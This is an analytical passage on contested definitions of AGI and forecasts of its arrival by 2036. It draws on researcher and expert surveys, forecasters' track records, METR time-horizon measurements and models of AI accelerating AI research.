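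The ten tasks set too high a standard to serve as a definition of human-level AGI. Only seven are below prize level, so a system can't complete eight without doing something worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and almost no human could do that. One reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that the prize-level tasks were verging on superintelligence, and Forrester repeats the point. Forrester also notes that Marcus had helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The tasks are reasonable as terms for a bet, since passing would leave little room for argument, but failing them doesn't show that a system is less general than a typical person.

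In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the bet, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That forecast is now nearly two years old and is of little use for judging how the bet stands after Astra.

### Standards that move both ways

Marcus's critics accuse him of setting harder tests whenever a machine passes the old ones. Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, gives examples. In 2020 Marcus published problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 could not solve. Two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them, and Marcus published 15 new ones. A year later GPT-4 solved most of those.

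This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that the next model will fail at the same things. It is weaker evidence that Marcus cheated, since a system that stops making one kind of mistake may still make others.

Standards have also fallen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that companies stopped requiring flexibility in unfamiliar situations and now accept high benchmark scores or the ability to do a share of paid work instead. Huang's changing definitions show how easily this can happen. Johnson thinks the underlying difficulty is "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support that judgment. The lack of a stable definition also prevents anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI.

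Marcus and Brundage fixed the tasks and threshold for their bet in advance, so neither can change the threshold before the judges meet, though people may disagree about whether they chose the right one.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money. According to Huxiu, Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed $13 billion by 2023. In return, it received a share of the revenue and an exclusive licence to sell products built on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI thought AGI would be too important for one company to own, so it insisted that Microsoft would lose its rights to anything developed after OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI.

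According to Huxiu, the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI never properly defined AGI. In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate profits of around $100 billion. This was easier to measure but had little to do with intelligence, since a very profitable advertising program might have met it.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company, and the two agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 they announced that the definition of AGI and the procedure for declaring it remained unchanged. In April they removed the contract terms that such a declaration would have triggered. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and the revenue share until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

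Under the old terms, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. If the board had formally declared AGI in March 2026, experts would have had to rule on the declaration with Microsoft's licence at stake. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his statement had no contractual effect. One reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, and he answered that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept connected with OpenAI's mission. Huxiu's commentator declines to infer a motive from the order of events, which seems fair, since companies have many reasons to prefer fixed dates.

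### Is the term still worth using?

Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no threshold of ability will produce sudden effects, because businesses and institutions take years or decades to adopt a technology. Observers could recognise the first nuclear explosion as a milestone at once, whereas a company's announcement that it has built AGI does not call for any particular action by businesses or governments.

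The reaction to Astra mostly fits their argument. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, although shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that interest rates would be a better signal than shares. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to interest rates after inflation, so investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10% would push those rates towards 10%. Interest rates barely moved in response to Astra, which suggests that investors don't expect very rapid economic growth soon. But a machine could equal a typical adult without causing such growth, especially if it were expensive to run.

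A threshold narrower than AGI had practical consequences. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company had slowed the release to do more safety testing, and restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. People could act on the classification because it specified an ability and a danger, which the term "AGI" does not.

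Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied to this kind of scepticism that a destination can be clear from a distance but become vague close up. Road signs to Paris are useful even to a driver who doesn't know which street marks the edge of the city. Similarly, researchers in 2002 could aim at AGI, and others could prepare for it, without a definition that would settle whether Astra qualifies.

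This is a good defence of the term as a name for a direction. How well the term works for predicting dates depends on how wide the range of disputed cases is. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put the arrival of AGI no later than 2023, while a system that met Bach's standard or passed Demis Hassabis's general relativity test might be many years away. If the range is that wide, two people can disagree about whether AGI will exist in 2036 while expecting the same machines.

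## How likely do forecasters think AGI is within ten years?

Large surveys of AI researchers and forecasters imply a chance of roughly 10% to 30% that AGI will exist by the end of 2036, depending on how the question defines it. They therefore support the *ten-year claim*, that AGI is less likely than not to exist by then. But some leading figures at AI companies expect it within about three years, and changes in the wording of survey questions have moved the answers by decades. Also, superforecasters, who have a strong measured record of predicting world events, have recently greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

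### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents were randomly assigned one of two questions, neither of which used the term AGI. The first was about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was about *full automation of labour*, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents to both were told to ignore work in which being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not it was adopted.

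| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, though the questions describe almost the same machines. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too.

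Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they point out two differences in how they asked. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all 69 years. The group asked about occupations also had to think through specific jobs first. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate, such as midwifery, will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. If that is the main reason, the later date may be more carefully considered, or it may reflect too much attention to one hard case.

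Another change in wording also moved the dates. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which given probabilities would be reached. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the individual survey answers. Some respondents were asked how likely AI was to be able to do all tasks, or all occupations, within ten years (by 2033). The median answer was 10% for all tasks and 0% for all occupations. Answers varied widely, and about one respondent in seven gave at least a 50% chance for all tasks.

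Adamczewski also combined the two questions into one estimate, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found that people had reported the earlier, task-based date of 2047 far more widely than the date for occupations, so anyone who has seen only the 2047 date has a misleading idea of what the researchers said.

For the end of 2036, the original curve for tasks gives a probability of about 30%, since it passes 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. The curve for occupations gives just under 10%, and Adamczewski's combined estimate is below 20%.

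Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. This would seriously skew the results if people who expected AGI soon were much more likely to reply. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely than others to reply and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so their lower response rate makes the published dates slightly too late. Grace still recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

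### How the dates have moved

The same team had run the survey twice before. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Over the next year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The 50% date for full automation of labour first moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives a median of 100 years until a 50% chance of full automation. By 2023 the median answer to that version of the question was 70 years.

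AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports the project's next survey, which it ran in December 2024. The paper's full title ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved closer again. But the answers are now two years old, and the researchers gave them before any model had scored 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

Other methods tend to give earlier dates than the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of the field, reports that central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from the computing power available for training AI, now fall in the 2030s. That range includes dates on both sides of the ten-year limit, so an estimate of 2033 would contradict the claim that AGI is unlikely within ten years, while one of 2038 would support it.

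### An expert panel in 2026

The most detailed recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI. The institute questions this panel regularly, and its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters.

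To count as AGI under the definition in the main text, a system must be on sale and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Fixing human performance at its 2025 level keeps the standard from rising as professionals get better AI tools. The 90th percentile matches the Expert level in Google DeepMind's grid, so the standard is well above the minimal AGI that Shane Legg describes. A system that met the standard for accountants, translators and programmers but not for judges would not qualify.

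A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, a commercial system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Under this definition, a system would have to beat the best translator in the world, but it could be useless in a few occupations and cost any amount to run. The institute uses the main text's definition when it reports its results, so that definition is the better guide to interpreting them.

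The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. The institute then asked when it would arrive if it did. Multiplying those answers by 80% gives a rough overall chance:

| Date | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance by 2036 must be lower than the 20% by 2039. It would be about 15% if the chance were the same in every year until 2039. The same rough method gives an overall chance of 50% by about 2057, seven years after the headline date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

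These products are only approximate, because the median of several products is not usually the product of the medians. Suppose the panel had three members:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | If so, chance by 2039 | That person's overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second panelist | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third panelist | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 9% |

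Multiplying the two medians gives 20%, but the median panelist's answer is 9%. With different answers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low instead. To get an exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's answers before taking the median.

Forecasters were also predicting whether more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, rather than whether it would exist. Someone might be sure that a machine will meet the definition in 2035 but expect the panel to argue about it until 2040, much as people are now arguing about Astra. That person would answer 2040.

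An earlier LEAP question caused confusion for a similar reason. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, but changed the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two would differ if, for example, every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The average prediction would be 23%, but the probability that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.

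Differences in definition don't fully explain the different dates. LEAP's standard is lower than high-level machine intelligence, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel had also seen two and a half more years of progress than the researchers surveyed in 2023. Yet its 50% date is about ten years later than the date those researchers gave for machines doing every task. The choice of respondents and the format of the question can evidently matter as much as what is being forecast.

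The panel has since come to expect a somewhat larger effect from AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked the same people to predict AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The second round closed almost four months before the release of Astra, so the panel's dates for AGI might well be earlier now.

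### What people at AI companies expect

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, or about 2028 to 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that earlier that year his estimate was three to five years, although other outlets give different earlier figures. His forecast is among the earliest, even though his test for AGI, whether a machine could derive general relativity, is among the most demanding.

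In November 2026 Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Minimal AGI is a much easier milestone than AGI as LEAP defines it, so his forecast is compatible with LEAP's version arriving far later.

Ordinary staff at Anthropic also expect fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their views with those of US adults in August 2026. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

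People at AI companies see unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also use AI heavily in work that suits it, such as programming, and may be too quick to assume it will do as well in other jobs. Executives have a further reason to be optimistic, because the prospect of AGI helps them raise money.

| Who, and when | What would have to exist | What the forecast implies for the end of 2036 |
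|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | About 30% |
| The same survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Just under 10% |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A system that outperforms strong professionals in all desk work | About 15% |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | At least 65% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Expected seven or eight years before then |

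### Whose forecasts have held up?

It is too early to judge most forecasts of AGI. In 2016, a US government report said general AI was decades away. "Decades" means at least two, so the report is wrong only if AGI arrives before 2036. If AGI has already arrived, as Jensen Huang believes, the report was wrong, but by most of the stricter definitions of AGI it could still be right.

Some bold forecasts with shorter deadlines have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that records well-known predictions about AI, had judged five of them by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI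 would be writing 90% of code by then. Five cases are too few for a reliable success rate, particularly as the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions.

Todd (2026) judges company leaders more favourably in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over the 18 months Todd reviews, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Todd thinks a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

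The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger counts a prediction as a miss if the event doesn't happen by the deadline, while Todd measures how late it was. If a company leader predicts something for December and it happens the following June, the Ledger records a failure, while Todd records an error of six months. Todd's method is more useful for deciding whether AGI will exist by 2036, because an error of a year or so would hardly matter.

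Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so the scoring includes his own forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
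| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Economic output and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

On both tests, Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel. He has argued since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so the scoring is not neutral. But the test results are so far from the forecasts that a different selection could not reverse his conclusion about them.

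His review also covers a period of unusually fast progress. Over a longer period, researchers have sometimes been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues asked about 18 tasks, such as folding laundry, in both 2016 and later surveys, and the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them.

Superforecasters may already have corrected some of their mistake. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts about AI *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons on software tasks. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert forecast. Both groups expected a time horizon of about three and a half hours by the end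 of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

### FrontierMath, forecast twice

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, by the end of 2025. The best score when the survey opened was 2%, and the median forecast was 40%. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the results a year later, gives the actual score as 40.7%.

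That forecast was very accurate, but while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score to 24%. Respondents who answered after the announcement only had to predict a rise from 24% to 40%.

The LEAP panel did much worse in the summer of 2025, even though it had more information. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than what AI Digest's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, and most of the panel was more cautious than Todd. He had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years before that date.

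Todd gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he predicted a rate between the old one and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles every year, a rise from 2% to 4% will be followed by 8% and then 16%, but a forecaster who assumes it will keep gaining two points a year will expect 6% and then 8%.

Researchers' forecasts were even less accurate for unsolved problems. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, assuming that AI would find it much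 harder to come up with a new idea than to answer a difficult question with a known answer.

### What a correct benchmark forecast is worth

Half of AI Digest's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040, but they were mostly early in their careers and followed AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They were right about FrontierMath, though their accuracy does not favour the earlier dates. Epoch AI found that those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

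Forecasters can agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil. Lifland, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had a median date for AGI of about 2031 at the time of the comparison. Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades. An important difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

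Erdil's side can argue that the tests are tidier than real work. RE-Bench, another benchmark in the survey, measures how well AI does machine-learning research. AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 1.1, where 1 is the level of a human expert, and the result was 1.13. But RE-Bench's problems give quick feedback and rarely require several pieces of work at once, whereas a real research project can involve millions of lines of code. So a score above 1 does not mean that AI can replace the researchers.

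Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, since customers pay for work they want done. AI Digest's respondents, who were unusually optimistic about AI, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even if respondents had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

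In Todd's comparisons, the errors generally get smaller as the measure gets closer to the whole economy. Forecasters were off by years on mathematics, moderately low on the use of AI at work, and right that employment would not change much. How wrong they are likely to be about AGI depends heavily on which of these it resembles. Todd had expected AI to take about five years to reach a level on FrontierMath that it reached in just over one. If LEAP's experts were wrong by the same factor about AGI, their median date would move from 2050 to about 2031. If they were only as wrong as forecasters were about AI's use at work, it would still be after 2036.

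LEAP's definition covers every desk job, including many where answers are harder to check than in mathematics, so the smaller correction seems more plausible. But the correct forecasts about employment are weak evidence for the smaller correction, because employers need time to reorganise work around a new technology. Employment could look normal in the year a machine first met the definition.

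## Why do some expect AGI within ten years?

The case for AGI by the end of 2036 rests mainly on two arguments. First, the tasks that AI systems can complete have been getting longer, at a pace that would take them from a week's work to a year's work by about 2028. Second, AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI, so progress could become faster still. Most of the evidence for both comes from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and researchers disagree about how much of it applies to other work.

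### How METR measures the length of a task

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR proposed the time horizon because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals it hires, who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

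Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

The AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to:

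P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

- P is the chance that the AI completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the AI's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.
- β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. METR publishes only those two figures for each model, but the same curve gives a horizon for any success rate:

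| Success rate required | Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | About 20 seconds |

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long Opus 4.6 can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Huxiu attributed the same pair of figures to GPT-6 Astra, apparently by mistake, since METR's later estimate for Astra is much higher.

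The last row of the table is also less alarming than it looks. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks.

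When answers are easy to check, an unreliable system can try again. Four independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate have a 94% chance of producing at least one success. But attempts are often not independent. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group.

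### Extending the trend to a year of work

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. By early 2026 METR's test suite had too few tasks hard enough for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a suite of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, or about 131 days counting only models released since 2023.

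Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one working year, or 2,000 hours, would take a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At 80% success, METR measured a horizon of about 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview in the spring, and reaching 2,000 hours from there would take 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | One-year horizon at 50% success | One-year horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | Early 2029 |
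| 131 days | November 2028 | August 2029 |
| 196.5 days | December 2029 | April 2031 |
| 12 months | July 2032 | August 2035 |
| 24 months | March 2038 | December 2044 |

The 50% date would fall after 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than 21 months, about six times the current figure. The 80% date would fall after 2036 if the doubling time averaged 14 months. People who trust the trend therefore find it hard to see how the milestone could take more than ten years.

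Errors in the starting point matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in measuring how long tasks take people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR estimates, the date when the horizon reaches one year is only about four months later at the current pace.

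A change in the pace would matter a great deal, and there are reasons to expect one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, argued that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, they can't keep increasing its computing power so quickly. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

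The doubling time may also mean different things at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Models passed through the easier range before 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may reflect the tasks rather than the models. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which makes extrapolating from today's horizon more reliable.

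Even a one-year horizon would not be AGI, because METR's tasks cover so little of human work. It might not even be enough to replace programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, once estimated that replacing them would require an 80% horizon of three years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower his estimate to one year.

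### The same models at work

The tasks that AI agents can complete look much shorter inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures from November, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. By contrast, METR's tests suggest that the best models can complete about half of tasks that take a week. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models.

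*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks have misled forecasters. Naam's figures imply an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The essay compares these with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. That estimate was converted from scores on another index, and it is far above the three hours that METR had measured in the spring. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and is 41 for Google.

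Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors have never seen the project before, so a task that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less. Naam also discusses the objection that real assignments may include some that nobody could complete. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still be badly organised and hard to maintain.

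More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend. If this continues, the dates in the table above are much too early for real work. Four months is a short period, though, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The second argument is that if AI makes AI researchers faster, they build better AI sooner, and the better AI makes them faster still. This argument doesn't depend on today's trend continuing by itself.

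The AI Futures Project has tried to put dates on this process. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a model based on how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. They now prefer it to time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be long enough to replace programmers. A simple version predicts when an *automated coder* will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It needs three numbers:

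months needed = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

- u is the current speed-up. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so u − 1 is the part AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2.
- D is how many months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimate was 5.
- U is the speed-up that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimate was 20.

The part that AI adds must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Less favourable values give later dates:

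| Doubling time of the added part | Current speed-up 2x | Current speed-up 1.2x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| 10 months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| 20 months | September 2033 | July 2037 |

The range from a METR study of programmers had a 1.2x speed-up at the top. METR thought the result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. On those figures, the gain over working without AI doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo chose more cautious values, but the survey still influenced them. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) considered an earlier staff survey very weak evidence because the sample was small, the wording was a problem, and people find such questions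 hard to answer accurately.

The doubling time will still be right if staff exaggerate the added part by the same factor every time, but not if their enthusiasm is growing, which seems quite possible at a company whose products are improving so quickly.

### From automated coding to every kind of expertise

A company with an automated coder could still need people to decide what to build. The AI Futures Project's later milestone is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than the Forecasting Research Institute used for AGI, so AGI by the institute's definition could arrive earlier.

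In the project's full model, automated coding makes experiments faster to set up and run. AI also gets better at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and interpret the results. The company discovers better training methods, trains a stronger model with them, and uses that model in the next round of research.

Several things could slow this down. Each improvement has to wait for a new training run, a delay the August version added to the model. Halstead allowed for unforeseen obstacles by making the step from automated coding to top-expert-dominating AI last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. Lifland pointed out that the model assumes training data will improve in step with algorithms, which may be wrong. This could be a serious problem outside AI research, because even an AI that has mastered training methods needs some way to learn whether its advice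 to a patient or its management of a factory was good.

The project also checks its forecasts against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They graded their own work, and the result depends on the averaging method. Averaging individual predictions, rather than grouping them by category first, raised the February figure to 75%. Still, even the 65% pace would delay a scenario that many readers took for science fiction by only months or a couple of years, which is short relative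 to a ten-year forecast.

### Has the speed-up begun?

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

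The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

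Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models continue along the faster trend. He thinks this rules out the alternative explanation that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then returned to its old rate, although that was a reasonable reading of the public models.

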